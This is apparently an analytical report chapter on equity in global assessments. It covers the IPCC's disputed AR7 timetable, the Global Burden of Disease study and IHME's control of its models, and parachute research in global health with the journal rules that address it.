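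Commissioned research has the clearest link to a later report. IDRC, a Canadian development research funder, paid for work by African scholars ahead of the IPCC's sixth assessment. Debra Roberts, who co-chaired the volume on impacts, called its Africa chapter the "clearest and most comprehensive review of the continent" in any IPCC report. CDKN's *IPCC produces strongest-ever assessment of African climate evidence* credits "modest but highly targeted funding support". Both organisations have an interest in saying the funding helped, and Roberts was praising her own volume, but the chapter does contain more than its predecessor. It lists greater confidence about changes in heat and rainfall, more estimates of future risk, and new assessments of adaptation finance and of loss and damage.

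The studies of research gaps show how quickly targeted work can reach a report. The volume on impacts covered papers that journals had accepted by 1 September 2021. Overland and colleagues' paper on funding was accepted on 31 August, and the accepted version of Callaghan and colleagues' paper is dated the same day. Christopher Trisos of the University of Cape Town co-wrote the funding paper and helped to lead the Africa chapter, which relies on both papers for its account of what is missing. This is a rare case where content in a chapter can be traced to an author who works in Africa. He and his colleagues added a good description of the gap, but the chapter still had to fill it with evidence from elsewhere.

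Maps of missing research would be more useful at the start of a cycle. *Information Retrieval for Climate Impact* (2025) proposes that the IPCC use them when it outlines a report. Funders would then have several years to pay for the missing studies before the deadline for new papers. That is enough time to digitise a country's rainfall records or survey its flooded districts, but not enough for a new weather station to reveal a trend.

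## The dispute over the timetable of the seventh IPCC assessment

Governments have failed six times since January 2024 to agree on when the AR7 reports are due, so researchers who want their work included still don't know the deadline for new papers. Most of the governments that have taken a side want all three volumes out by late 2028, when the members of the Paris Agreement finish their second global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress on climate change. A smaller group wants the volumes on impacts and mitigation to come out in 2029, arguing mainly that a quicker schedule would keep poorer countries from taking part.

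### From Istanbul to Addis Ababa

IPCC assessment cycles usually last longer than the five years between stocktakes, so their schedules drift apart. During the sixth cycle, an IPCC task group considered shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway through, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for the stocktakes. The task group ended in deadlock, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network. The IPCC did not have to settle the question then, because the first stocktake and the sixth assessment both finished in 2023.

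The dispute arose in Istanbul in January 2024, after parties to the UN climate convention invited the IPCC to time its work for the second stocktake. Many delegations made this timing a priority and others distrusted it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024). Governments agreed on which reports the IPCC would write, but could not settle the delivery dates of the three volumes, either in Istanbul or in Sofia that summer. Dawn reported that in Hangzhou in early 2025 they let work go ahead without a firm deadline. The United States, which had pushed in Istanbul for an early assessment, did not attend the Hangzhou meeting and has since left the IPCC.

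In Lima in October 2025, the IPCC proposed approving the volumes in May, June and July 2028. After objections, the co-chairs moved approval of the second volume to July and the third to September, and lengthened the reviews. Grenada called this a "compromise of a compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). Several governments then objected that the volumes' reviews overlapped with one another and with UN climate meetings.

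IPCC chair Jim Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the Bangkok meeting in March 2026 because he saw no sign of flexibility. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Kenya and others insisted on discussing it, and the panel added it on the first day. But some poorer members had stayed home because it wasn't listed, and other delegations had no mandate to negotiate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026).

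In Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed seven options for the timetable to four. The dates come from Bomzan. The last column of the table shows how many volumes would be published before the stocktake ends at the COP33 climate summit in November 2028.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation | Out before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 of 3 |
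| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 of 3 |

There is little dispute over the physical-science volume. For the volumes on impacts and mitigation, options 1 and 3 differ by nine and ten months. Even the early options would deliver these two volumes too late for the technical phase of the stocktake, which ends in June 2028. Antigua and Barbuda had suggested finishing all three volumes by April, but India pointed out that Skea's own paper no longer treated delivery before June as feasible. Missing the technical phase weakens the case for the early date but does not remove it, because the volumes could still inform ministers in November 2028.

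Skea suspended the session on 16 October without a decision. The dispute continued at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya, which ended on 22 November without an agreement on the reports, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *À la Cop 31, les efforts climatique plient face au lobby* (2026). The IPCC had asked governments to keep 1–3 December free to resume the session online and deal with the timetable and the budget. No outcome was public by 4 December.

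### What more time would buy

Kenya bases its case on workload. Patricia Nying'uro, its IPCC focal point, told reporters in Antalya that many scientists in developing countries get no time off from their regular jobs for IPCC work, and neither do the focal point teams. This fits the IPCC's survey, in which more than half of respondents named lack of time as an obstacle. In remarks published by allAfrica, Nying'uro also said that her region had historically been under-represented and that AR7 was a chance to remedy this.

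In Lima, Kenya called a slower schedule a "great equaliser". For reviews, this is a good argument. Suppose one person needs six weeks to review a draft volume, and governments have the same eight weeks to review the drafts on impacts and mitigation. A ministry with one reviewer can finish only one draft, while a ministry with six can finish both. If the second review period starts when the first ends, the one-person ministry can also finish both, and the larger ministry gains nothing.

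India's argument about publications is weaker. In Hindustan Times' *Concerned over bid to rush IPCC report* (2024), an Indian official said that research from developed countries would dominate under an early deadline, that this research mostly ignores equity and climate justice, and that Indian scientists need time to publish their own. But a later deadline also gives scientists in developed countries more time to publish. If developed countries produce 900 relevant papers a year and developing countries 100, ten more months add 750 papers from developed countries and about 83 from developing ones. The developing countries' share stays at 10%, and the IPCC's authors have about 833 more papers to read.

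Their share would rise only if their researchers had an unusually large number of papers nearly ready, or if somebody quickly funded more. Ten months may be enough to get a finished manuscript through peer review but is seldom enough to plan, fund and carry out a new study. Still, even a few extra papers would give authors something to cite.

The two sides also measure the available time differently. Antigua and Barbuda said that a cycle of about six and a half years would match the last two. Bomzan counts from August 2025, when the IPCC selected the authors, to the end of the technical phase, which is less than three years. Both are right, since the cycle began in July 2023 but governments took until February 2025 to agree on the outlines, which left less time for writing.

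Some governments also object to the stocktake deadline on principle. India called the stocktake "extraneous" to the IPCC, and Saudi Arabia said that a select group's political priorities shouldn't drive the schedule. Skea noted that the IPCC's rules call for coordinating its sessions with related international meetings where possible. Choosing a date because of the stocktake is political, whether the date falls before or after it.

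### What delay would cost

On 21 October the Least Developed Countries group, which represents the poorest countries in the UN climate talks, said repeated delays would make the reports less useful to the stocktake. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that the group was especially worried about the volumes on impacts and mitigation. Under option 3 these countries would enter the final negotiations without the new chapters on finance and on losses and damages.

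Delay also hurts small governments more than large ones. A European ministry can commission its own review of recent research, but the most vulnerable countries usually can't and rely on the IPCC instead. Vanuatu made a related point in Lima, saying that a late report would deprive countries of scientific information before important meetings.

If the volumes are late, negotiators will have to rely on the sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023. They would then lack an agreed account of how far some warming might be reversible, a subject Varadhan (2026) mentions in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*. Lisa Schipper, an author of the sixth assessment, told Carbon Brief that governments could still use newer research, though no other report offers the same authoritative overview. The stocktake is meant to inform national pledges due a few years later, so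 a report published in mid-2029 could still reach the officials who write them. However, it would miss the stocktake and be four years old by the next one, in 2033.

After the Addis Ababa meeting, nearly 120 of the 664 AR7 authors (about 18%) promised in an open letter to keep working rigorously, promptly and inclusively. According to UA.News, they also wrote that an assessment can't serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it is meant to inform. The authors who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree, since many scientists may not want to take sides between governments.

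### Is inclusion a pretext?

Before the Addis Ababa meeting, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island states signed a letter criticising "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases". AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes the letter. Laurence Tubiana, who heads the European Climate Foundation, called the push for delay political rather than scientific.

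The list of countries gives some support to this charge. Asianet Newsable, citing the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that in Addis Ababa, Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported 2029. Five of the eight are large oil or gas exporters, and neither Russia nor Belarus counts as a developing country in the UN climate talks.

Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima meeting for the Quaker UN Office, offers better evidence. She told Carbon Brief that the blocking governments had complained about matters such as holidays during review periods, while small islands and many of the least developed countries, which have even less capacity, had not. She suspected these complaints hid reasons nobody would state in public. But she also thought the same governments had genuine concerns about equity in climate models, and that the co-chairs had not engaged enough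 with their proposals.

The charge does not fit Kenya well, because the country gets about 90% of its electricity from renewable sources. The suspicion is also mutual, as the Indian official claimed in 2024 that developed countries wanted early findings so they could tailor the result to their own viewpoint.

Whether a government's argument is sound doesn't depend on its motive. A ministry with one reviewer can't handle two volumes at once, whether a Kenyan or a Saudi delegate points this out. Motive matters more for predicting whether a concession will lead to a deal. A government that wants better reviews should accept help with reviewing, while one that wants no new mitigation report before November 2028 will probably find another objection. In Lima the co-chairs lengthened the reviews and the objections continued, which suggests that some governments may want delay. But some reviews still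 overlapped, so the objections could also have reflected a remaining problem with workload.

Poorer countries were divided, so neither side can claim to speak for them. At the meeting in Lima, Nepal, the Gambia, Haiti and Vanuatu supported the IPCC's proposals, while Kenya, Zimbabwe and South Africa opposed them.

### Zambia's proposal

In Addis Ababa, Zambia suggested that the IPCC could deliver the reports before the stocktake and still protect participation by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo took similar positions.

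Antigua and Barbuda had said in Lima that avoiding every overlap was not feasible. But avoiding the worst overlaps looks possible. The main government review of each volume lasts at least eight weeks, so three in a row would take at least 24 weeks. Some overlap would probably remain, because governments also do a final review of each volume and have other IPCC reports to read.

The offer of support addresses Kenya's complaint more directly than a later date does, because an author who gets no leave from her job lacks time to work on the report. If she can give the IPCC one day a week, a ten-month extension gives her about 43 more days. Paying her employer to release her for a second day each week for ten months would give her the same 43 days within the existing schedule. Nying'uro herself said that good representation depends as much on capacity as on the timetable. Mary Robinson, the former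 president of Ireland, accepts that African countries' concerns are legitimate but doesn't think they justify delaying the report.

Robinson's position is convincing only if the support arrives, and the IPCC's trust fund is already shrinking. Rich governments that want the reports in 2028 could strengthen their case by paying for authors' and reviewers' time themselves.

### How consensus turns disagreement into delay

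About a dozen developing countries and Russia are insisting on a later schedule, according to UA.News. Because the panel decides by consensus, the larger group of countries that want an earlier schedule can't set a date without them. In Bangkok, Germany and France wanted the minutes to show who had said what. India replied that it doesn't matter how many countries speak for or against a position.

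Small islands can block a 2029 date, and India can block a 2028 one. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), Skea had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026, so a government that prefers 2029 may get its way by continuing to disagree. The least developed countries want the earlier date, but they supported Skea's decision to suspend the Addis Ababa meeting once small delegations had to fly home, because they didn't want it to continue without broad participation.

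The authors have kept writing. By late October 2026, the groups working on physical science and impacts were preparing for reviews of their first drafts, and the mitigation group was finishing its first draft. Authors in poorer countries are working without the extra time that Kenya wants or the extra support that Zambia proposed, and they don't know whether governments will approve the reports before the stocktake.

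## The Global Burden of Disease study and its collaborator network

The Global Burden of Disease study is global health's closest equivalent to a standing worldwide assessment. Governments can delay an IPCC report by withholding their agreement, but no government has to approve this study. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle runs it with core funding from the Gates Foundation. The foundation backed the institute's launch in 2007 with a ten-year grant of $105 million (Mathers, 2020, *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*). *In the eye of the beholder* later put the foundation's support at about $35 million a year.

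The latest edition, GBD 2023, came out in October 2025. It covers 375 diseases and injuries and 88 risk factors across 204 countries and territories (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*). The study's network has more than 17,000 collaborators from 167 countries (Bhutta, 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*), while the IPCC has 664 authors. By headcount, the study is far more international than any climate assessment, but one institute does most of the modelling.

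### Adding up death and disability

The World Bank commissioned the first study in 1992 to help it compare the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of the World Health Organization (WHO) led the work, which introduced the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life.

Analysts calculate DALYs in two parts. For each death, they count the years the person would have had left under a standard life table. WHO's recent version assumes a life expectancy at birth of 92 for everyone, so a child's death counts the same in Chad as in Japan, unlike in the 1995 IPCC chapter. For illness, they multiply the number of people with a condition by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death).

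Suppose that in one year, a two-year-old in a town dies of malaria, three 70-year-olds die of heart disease, and 400 people have back pain all year. The child loses 90 years of life, each of the older people loses 20, and back pain has a weight of 0.2.

| | Deaths | DALYs | DALYs if future years count 3% less each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 1 | 90 | 31 |
| Heart disease | 3 | 60 | 45 |
| Back pain | 0 | 80 | 80 |

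Murray and Lopez wanted a new measure because a count of deaths ranks heart disease first and leaves out back pain. But the last column shows how much the new ranking depends on the formula. Discounting future years, roughly as early editions did, moves malaria from first place to last. The 2010 edition dropped the discount. Like the rule for dividing up carbon sinks, the discount was a value choice inside a technical formula, and whoever controls the formula makes that choice for every country.

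### Countries with few records

About 61 million people died in 2023. Countries reported a cause to WHO for only about 21 million of them, and only about 12 million of those records had a usable cause, according to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). Nearly a third of countries have never reported causes of death, according to UNB's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026). Modellers have to estimate the causes that are missing or unusable.

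*Global estimates of country health indicators* (AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan, 2017) describes how analysts produce an estimate by calculating what they can from the data, correcting for known biases, and predicting whatever is missing. For child deaths in Canada, calculating from the data is nearly enough, because Canada registers almost every birth and death. Guinea-Bissau has only a few surveys and censuses, so its estimates depend much more on the statistical model.

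When a country has no data, analysts usually borrow from countries with a similar income or location. Tichenor and Sridhar (2020) point out in *Metric partnerships* that IHME can therefore publish malaria figures for the Central African Republic, where civil war has disrupted disease surveillance since 2012. But if a model gives a country the death rate typical of its income, the figure can't show whether the country's malaria programme has just collapsed or is doing unusually well.

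Estimates for the poorest countries therefore rely most heavily on modelling rather than measurement, and new data can change them a lot. For sub-Saharan Africa, GBD 2023 put deaths among women and girls aged 15 to 29 from causes such as childbirth, road accidents and meningitis 61% above earlier estimates, according to Reporter.gr's *Έρευνα*. Some results still look odd. Bhutta notes that the health loss attributed to poor child growth in Yemen and Sudan is several times lower than in neighbouring Somalia and Ethiopia, which doesn't fit other estimates of undernutrition. He suspects scarce data are part of the reason.

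IHME has published uncertainty ranges since the 2010 edition, and these should make readers cautious about its estimates. But AbouZahr and colleagues report that policymakers and journalists want a single number.

### Who controls the models

The 2010 edition began as a joint project. Nine of the fifteen original members of its core scientific team came from outside IHME, including Mathers, who managed WHO's own burden of disease work. He writes that around 2011 and 2012 five outside members left because IHME refused them access to data and a say in crucial decisions about methods. WHO then declined to endorse the results. Their majority gave the outside members little control while IHME held the data and ran the models.

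This is one side's account, though other researchers had a similar experience. Mathers quotes a team led by Alkema that tried to find out why IHME's estimates of child mortality differed from the UN's. Ten months after IHME published its paper, the team still didn't have the data.

The differences were large. Mathers gives these examples:

| | IHME | WHO and other UN bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria deaths, 2010 | 1.24 million | 655,000 |
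| Malaria deaths at age 5 and over, 2010 | over 500,000 | under 100,000 |
| Pneumonia deaths under age 5, 2010 | 850,000 | 1.4 million |
| Deaths at ages 5–14, 2010 | 817,000 | 1.44 million |
| Child tuberculosis cases, about 2013 | under 200,000 | 530,000 |

The tuberculosis figure was hard to defend, because countries had notified WHO of about 350,000 cases in 2012 alone. Later survey data on deaths at ages 5 to 14 were much closer to the UN's figure. Experts at a WHO meeting traced the malaria gap to verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms. Many diseases cause fever, so the estimate of adult malaria deaths depends heavily on how analysts interpret the answers.

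Having two sets of estimates confused users, but it also exposed mistakes that a single set would have hidden. Finding out why the estimates differed was harder. The Gates Foundation convened a meeting on the pneumonia figures, where participants recommended testing both groups' methods with different sets of data. Mathers says that nobody carried out the full comparison because IHME wouldn't share its input data or software.

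Shiffman and Shawar consider global health statistics a public good and use IHME's figures in their own research. They think the deepest concern of the study's critics is power, because institutions in rich countries choose the indicators, gather the data and use the results to press poorer governments. In *Strengthening accountability of the global health metrics enterprise* (2020), they argue that these concerns get too little attention and that several of the major organisations involved are not accountable enough. *The IHME in the Shifting Landscape of Global Health Metrics* (Mahajan, 2019) describes how donors' reliance on the institute has helped to sideline WHO.

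Tichenor and Sridhar also point to a conflict of interest. The Gates Foundation pays for most of the study and is one of WHO's largest funders, so it has outsized control over how the success of its own investments is measured. They don't show that the foundation ever changed a number, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it had, because they can't rerun the models.

The critics also worry that global estimates weaken the case for better national statistics, because a health minister who can get a figure from Seattle for free may not want to pay for a death registry. This is plausible, and AbouZahr and colleagues note that central modelling costs far less than building a country's own capacity. But the evidence is limited, and some of it suggests the opposite. AbouZahr and colleagues also report that officials in Chile, and later in South Africa and Iran, used poor international rankings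 to push politicians to improve data and health programmes.

The World Bank took the worry seriously when it built an index of countries' health and education. Its president had announced a partnership with IHME, but the Bank's team decided that too many of the institute's estimates rested on scarce data. A team member explained that if the Bank used them, ministers wouldn't recognise the numbers and staff would lose a chance to argue for better data collection.

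### IHME's reply

Murray made his main argument after leaving WHO in 2003, before IHME existed. He argued that WHO couldn't measure health impartially because the same numbers were used to judge its own departments and because member governments pressed it to accept biased data. IHME's independence was meant to solve both problems.

Mathers, who approved WHO's statistics for about 14 years, confirms part of the charge. Departments sometimes interpreted data to get lower numbers, which suggested success, or higher ones, which helped to raise money. He made them revise the figures. Some governments also pushed hard for changes. He says senior managers failed only once to back WHO's methods fully, over a country for which WHO had no data. WHO had borrowed an imputed figure from IHME and couldn't fully defend it.

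IHME defends modelling on the grounds that people too often read a missing estimate as the absence of a problem. The African heatwaves missing from the main disaster database support this. Still, a publisher can fill a gap and clearly mark the figure as a guess. WHO's old yearbooks printed doubtful figures in italics and left blanks where WHO had no acceptable figure, while its newer ones often present measured and modelled figures in the same way.

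IHME replies to the complaint about secrecy that some of its data are confidential. Mathers answers that IHME also refused to give UN analysts the relevant datasets with the confidential parts removed. Independence from governments is a good reason for IHME to choose its own methods, but it doesn't require IHME to withhold data it is free to share.

### What the remedies changed

The collaborator network has grown from about 100 scientists in the first study. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on mortality in the latest edition, has well over a thousand authors, many at universities in Africa and Asia. Collaborators supply data, comment on results and get credit, which is more than much primary research in poorer countries offers local researchers. For the 2017 edition, they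 supplied 2,842 new data sources out of a total of 68,781.

The collaborator network has widened authorship and review and brought in some data, but IHME still runs the models in Seattle, and collaborators have limited power over the estimates. A doctor in Uganda who thinks the malaria figure is wrong can object and send IHME a hospital survey, but Mathers says the institute does most of the analysis centrally and keeps control of decisions about it.

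National burden studies have given countries more control over their estimates. In the 2000s, WHO gave countries linked spreadsheets containing its own estimates. National teams could replace any estimate with better local figures and see how the totals changed. Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa and Thailand have since produced estimates from their own data and assumptions. Bangladesh and Ghana have applied burden-of-disease methods to national data without attempting a full study.

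HIV is the best example of countries learning to make their own estimates. UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, ran regional workshops and provided software simple enough for users to see how their data led to the result. Most countries can now make their own HIV estimates. AbouZahr and colleagues, two of whom worked at WHO, say this took many years and many millions of dollars, at a time when donors put HIV ahead of almost everything else. Similar work on child and maternal deaths has had much less money. A national team also needs some local data to replace values the model would otherwise estimate, so the countries with the weakest records gain least.

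The GATHER standard addresses secrecy by listing 18 items that anyone publishing global health estimates should report. These include the funders, every data source, each step of the analysis, the reasons for changes since the last edition and a way to get the computer code. Researchers should also share the input data, but if the law or the data's owner forbids this, they may name someone to contact instead. WHO's advisers on health statistics set up a working group in 2014, with IHME taking part, and it published the standard in 2016.

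IHME agreed to follow GATHER and began to publish code and a much fuller catalogue of data. Mathers considers this a considerable improvement, but wrote in 2020 that outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce even a single result. Most input data remained unavailable, IHME didn't fully document its adjustments, and few universities had the computers or staff to run the models. AI companies could similarly disclose information about their evidence without giving outsiders access to it.

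IHME's 2018 agreement with WHO might have concentrated control further. It aimed at a single joint study, going beyond a looser agreement from 2015. This would have given WHO a say in the study but removed the world's main alternative set of estimates. Tichenor and Sridhar warned of a monopoly on global health data. Governments also resisted. When WHO tried in 2018 to adopt an IHME index of access to health care, a UN expert group rejected it as too far removed from countries' own data.

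WHO and IHME still produce separate estimates. WHO (2026) released its own on 2 October 2026, covering 2000 to 2023. The two sources disagree about the recovery from the pandemic. *Global Life Expectancy Sees Post-COVID Rebound* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that, in IHME's estimates, life expectancy had returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2023, at 76.3 years for women and 71.5 for men. WHO finds that women's life expectancy had fully recovered but that overall life expectancy was still slightly below its 2019 level. The two sets of estimates are more independent for deaths than for disability, because WHO's earlier editions took most of their disability figures from IHME.

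Both organisations also depend on household surveys in countries that don't register most deaths, and the United States has stopped supporting the largest survey programme. Unless somebody replaces those surveys, the organisations' modellers will have to guess more. Bhutta wants governments to invest in registering births and deaths, and he points out that Kyrgyzstan, with a national income of about $1,200 per person, already keeps a complete register of births.

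## Parachute research in global health and the journal rules against it

The Global Burden of Disease study depends on other people's surveys, hospital records and trials, and in poorer countries those people often get little credit. At its worst this is parachute research. *Equity in global health research* (Saleh, Masekela and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for studies that outsiders, usually from high-income countries, carry out in a host country with little local involvement and little acknowledgement of the staff, data and facilities they relied on. Authorship parasitism, which is narrower and easier to spot, means publishing a paper about a country with no author affiliated with that country.

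Missing authorship credit also affects who is chosen for global assessments. The IPCC's selectors judge candidates partly by their publications, so a Malawian doctor who gathered the data for ten papers but is not named as an author on any of them would seem to have no research experience.

In an ordinary collaboration, people in the host country help choose the question, can use the data and get credit in proportion to their work. The author list shows only the credit, and sometimes shows it misleadingly. *Consensus statement on measures to promote equitable authorship* (Morton, Vercueil and colleagues, 2021) describes papers that look parasitic but aren't. A researcher may write about her home country while on a temporary post abroad, or may need a foreign employer to publish safely on the effects of a dictator's war. Other papers look equitable but list a local author who only lent a name.

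### A trial with two countries missing

Suppose researchers in London run a malaria trial in Kenya, Malawi, Mozambique and Zambia. The paper has twelve authors: eight in London, three in Kenya and one in Malawi. Is this parachute research?

Rees, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Where there is no local author*, count a paper as authorship parasitism only if none of its authors works in any of the countries studied. The study under discussion doesn't meet that definition, since even one Kenyan author would have been enough to rule it out. *Authorship inequalities in global health research* (Skrivankova, Hossmann and colleagues, 2023) explains that the southern African branch of IeDEA, an international collaboration that pools the records of HIV patients, aims to include an author from every country whose data a paper uses. By that stricter standard, the study lacks authors from Mozambique and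 Zambia. But when a study covers several of IeDEA's world regions, the branch requires an author from each region, not each country.

A third answer comes from researchers who run a platform for sharing data on malaria and other infections. They invite everyone who contributed data to join the analysis and the writing. But in *Secondary analysis and participation of those at the data source* (Merson, Guérin and colleagues, 2018), they do not ask journals to reject a paper because a country has no author on it.

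Their approach suits the malaria trial best, because whether the trial was parachute research depends on what happened in Mozambique and Zambia. The work in Zambia was ordinary collaboration if the Zambian team commented on the plan, had access to the data and turned down an offer of authorship. But if the team recruited a third of the patients, sent off the forms and heard nothing more until the paper came out, it was parachute research there, regardless of how well the London researchers treated the Kenyans.

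### What the counts show

A team led by Bethany Hedt-Gauthier examined 7,100 papers on health in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016. According to Harvard Medical School, where she works, 54% of the 43,429 authors and 53% of the first authors were from the country the paper was about. When a paper had an author from a top American university, the local share of first authors fell to 23%. In health research, the first author has usually done most of the work and written the draft, and the last is usually the senior person who led the project. These two positions count most towards a career.

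The 53% overstates how often papers from international partnerships have a local first author, because it includes papers with no outside partners. About 32% of all the papers had only local authors, and therefore a local first author. Among the rest, which had partners from North America, Europe or elsewhere in Africa, only about 31% had a local first author.

These figures don't prove that American partners push local researchers out of first place. An American who thought of the study, won the grant and wrote the paper might have been first author whoever the partners were. Having a partner also doesn't fully explain the problem, because 65% of first authors were local when the only partners were from other African countries. But 23% of those papers had no local author, so African researchers can do parachute research in each other's countries too.

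Rees and colleagues studied authorship parasitism on a larger scale. They used a program to match each study's countries with its authors' affiliations in 32,061 papers reporting original research in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2018. They found that 14.8% had no local author, from 7% for South Africa to 75% for Somalia. Hedt-Gauthier's team had found nearly 14%, so an estimate of about one in seven seems reliable for those years. Both teams searched PubMed, an American index that leaves out many African journals, so the rate across all published work is probably lower.

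Based on the figures in Rees and colleagues, 37% of multi-country studies had no local author, compared with about 13% of single-country studies. This is surprising, because an author from any one of the countries would have counted as local. Rees and colleagues suggest that when a study has many sites, no one takes responsibility for including local authors.

A more innocent explanation is that many of these papers come from small teams analysing existing data. About a quarter of the papers with fewer than five authors had no local author, compared with a tenth of the rest. An economist in London who downloads public surveys from twenty countries hasn't sidelined a local partner the way a trial team can, though she relies on the people who ran the surveys.

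Parachute research generally affects the poorest countries most, but the evidence on them is often limited. Vecchio, Nandawula and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Inequity in Global Health Research Conducted in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, searched family medicine journals based in high-income countries and found 1,030 articles, 431 of which reported relevant research. Researchers in high-income countries were the last authors on 21% of the papers about upper-middle-income countries, 37% for lower-middle-income countries and 50% for low-income countries. The last figure is based on only 22 papers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%.

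Foreign research teams' habits seem to matter as well as local resources. *Climate change and health in the Sahel*, a review of studies of the dry belt south of the Sahara, found that 63% of papers led from Europe had a co-author at an African institution, compared with 12% of papers led from North America. The shortage of laboratories and trained staff in the Sahel can't explain the difference, because both groups faced it. But the two groups may have studied different things, and a team working from satellite images needs local partners less than one working in clinics.

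### Grants, drafts and promotion

*Is Africa part of the partnership?* describes how most global health partnerships divide the work. African institutions provide the sites, patients, samples and data, and hire the people who do the collecting. Western institutions provide the money and most of the analysis, interpretation and writing. African investigators may therefore have to enforce a protocol they had no part in writing.

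The funding partner has often chosen the research question before anyone in the host country joins. *Global health collaborative research*, a commentary on authorship rules, cites a study of 1,593 papers on randomised trials from 1990 to 2013, which found that researchers from low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) were first or last authors least often when high-income countries funded the research and most often when LMICs did. Yaw Bediako, a molecular biologist at the University of Ghana, told Research Professional News, in *Continent is under-represented in authorship and rich-country collaborations worsen inequality*, that a lack of local research funding worsens the imbalance. In 2021 no African country had met the target of spending 1% of its national income on research, according to Morton and colleagues.

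Vecchio and colleagues found no link between funding and authorship, but more than half of the papers they studied had no funding, so the finding may not hold for expensive research. A family doctor can survey her own patients cheaply, whereas a vaccine trial costs millions, and whoever raises that money has a much stronger claim to lead the study.

The person who holds the draft also decides who is able to qualify as an author. Under the usual rules for medical journals, an author must contribute substantially to the work, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. A nurse who recruits 500 patients has contributed substantially, but she can't help to revise the paper if nobody sends her the draft. Morton and colleagues complain that teams have sometimes used these criteria to exclude people. They want teams to use them to include more people,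 for example by discussing drafts over WhatsApp with colleagues who lack a reliable computer.

University promotion committees reward publications and citations, and Hedt-Gauthier told Harvard Medical School that this encourages researchers at prominent universities to push to be first or last author. A junior researcher in Boston who gives up first authorship loses credit that would help her career. Vecchio and colleagues want universities to reward people for handing over leadership, which would change this incentive. Joint first authorship is an easier compromise, but PubMed doesn't record it, so one of the two still looks like the second author.

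These causes reinforce one another. A researcher with no first-author papers finds it harder to win a grant, and without a grant she joins the next study as a junior partner again. Morton and colleagues describe people in this position as "stuck in the middle".

### The rules and how journals enforce them

In June 2018 the editors of *The Lancet Global Health* condemned "parachutes and parasites" in an editorial. Merson and her colleagues wrote in to support them. Smith objected that the editors had understated the problem, and wrote in *Parasitic and parachute research in global health* (Smith, 2018) that many influential academics had built their careers on exploitative research and were still doing so.

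The TRUST code, formally the Global Code of Conduct for Research in Resource-Poor Settings, was published the same year. Merson and colleagues cite it to support consulting and involving the people who collected the data. The code binds researchers only where a funder or journal adopts it, as the European Commission has done for its research grants. Since 2022 the Nature Portfolio journals have encouraged authors to follow the code and to publish an optional statement about how they worked with local researchers. The Cape Town Statement, which grew out of a 2022 research integrity conference, asks funders and universities as well as journals to treat fairness as part of good research, but it has no means of enforcement.

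Some journals and one conference have gone further and set conditions for authors. Saleh and colleagues describe the forms that Cell Press and PLOS introduced. *Authorship of Publications Supported by NCI-Funded Grants Involving Low- and Middle-Income Countries* lists the three rules that follow those forms in the table. The last row is the proposal by Morton and colleagues.

| Who set the rule | What authors must provide | What happens if they don't |
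|---|---|---|
| Cell Press journals, 2021 | A questionnaire on inclusion and diversity, once the journal has accepted the paper | Nothing, because authors may opt out |
| PLOS journals, 2021 | A questionnaire that asks, among other things, why a paper has no local author | Accounts differ on whether it is compulsory |
| *The Lancet*, 2022 | Acknowledgement of African collaborators if the paper contains African data | Rejection |
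| *ecancermedicalscience*, 2020 | An author from an LMIC, or a significant impact in under-resourced settings | Rejection |
| Annual Symposium on Global Cancer Research, 2021 | A co-author affiliated with the LMIC studied | The organisers don't accept the abstract |
| Reflexivity statement, proposed 2021 | Answers to 15 questions about the partnership | Editors take it into account in deciding on the paper |

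The Cell Press form comes too late to affect the decision on a paper. Sources differ on whether the PLOS questionnaire is mandatory. Saleh and colleagues say editors may invite authors to complete it, but *Time to end parachute science* says foreign researchers must complete it. The difference matters because an editor who can choose whom to ask may never ask a well-known team.

The rules that threaten rejection also have gaps. *The Lancet* asks authors to acknowledge African collaborators, which a team might take to mean only thanking them at the end of the paper. Its rule also leaves out collaborators in countries outside Africa, such as Bangladesh or Bolivia. The "or" in the cancer journal's rule lets a team with no LMIC author qualify if its work matters enough to poorer countries. Of the rules in the table, only the symposium's clearly requires an author from the country studied.

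Morton and his colleagues devised the reflexivity statement after the journal *Anaesthesia* received a series of papers that its editors suspected of being parachute research. The group, made up of journal editors and researchers from Africa, Britain and Australia, agreed the proposal over three workshops. Researchers in a partnership between high-income countries and LMICs would explain how they worked together on a paper, and the journal would publish their explanation with it.

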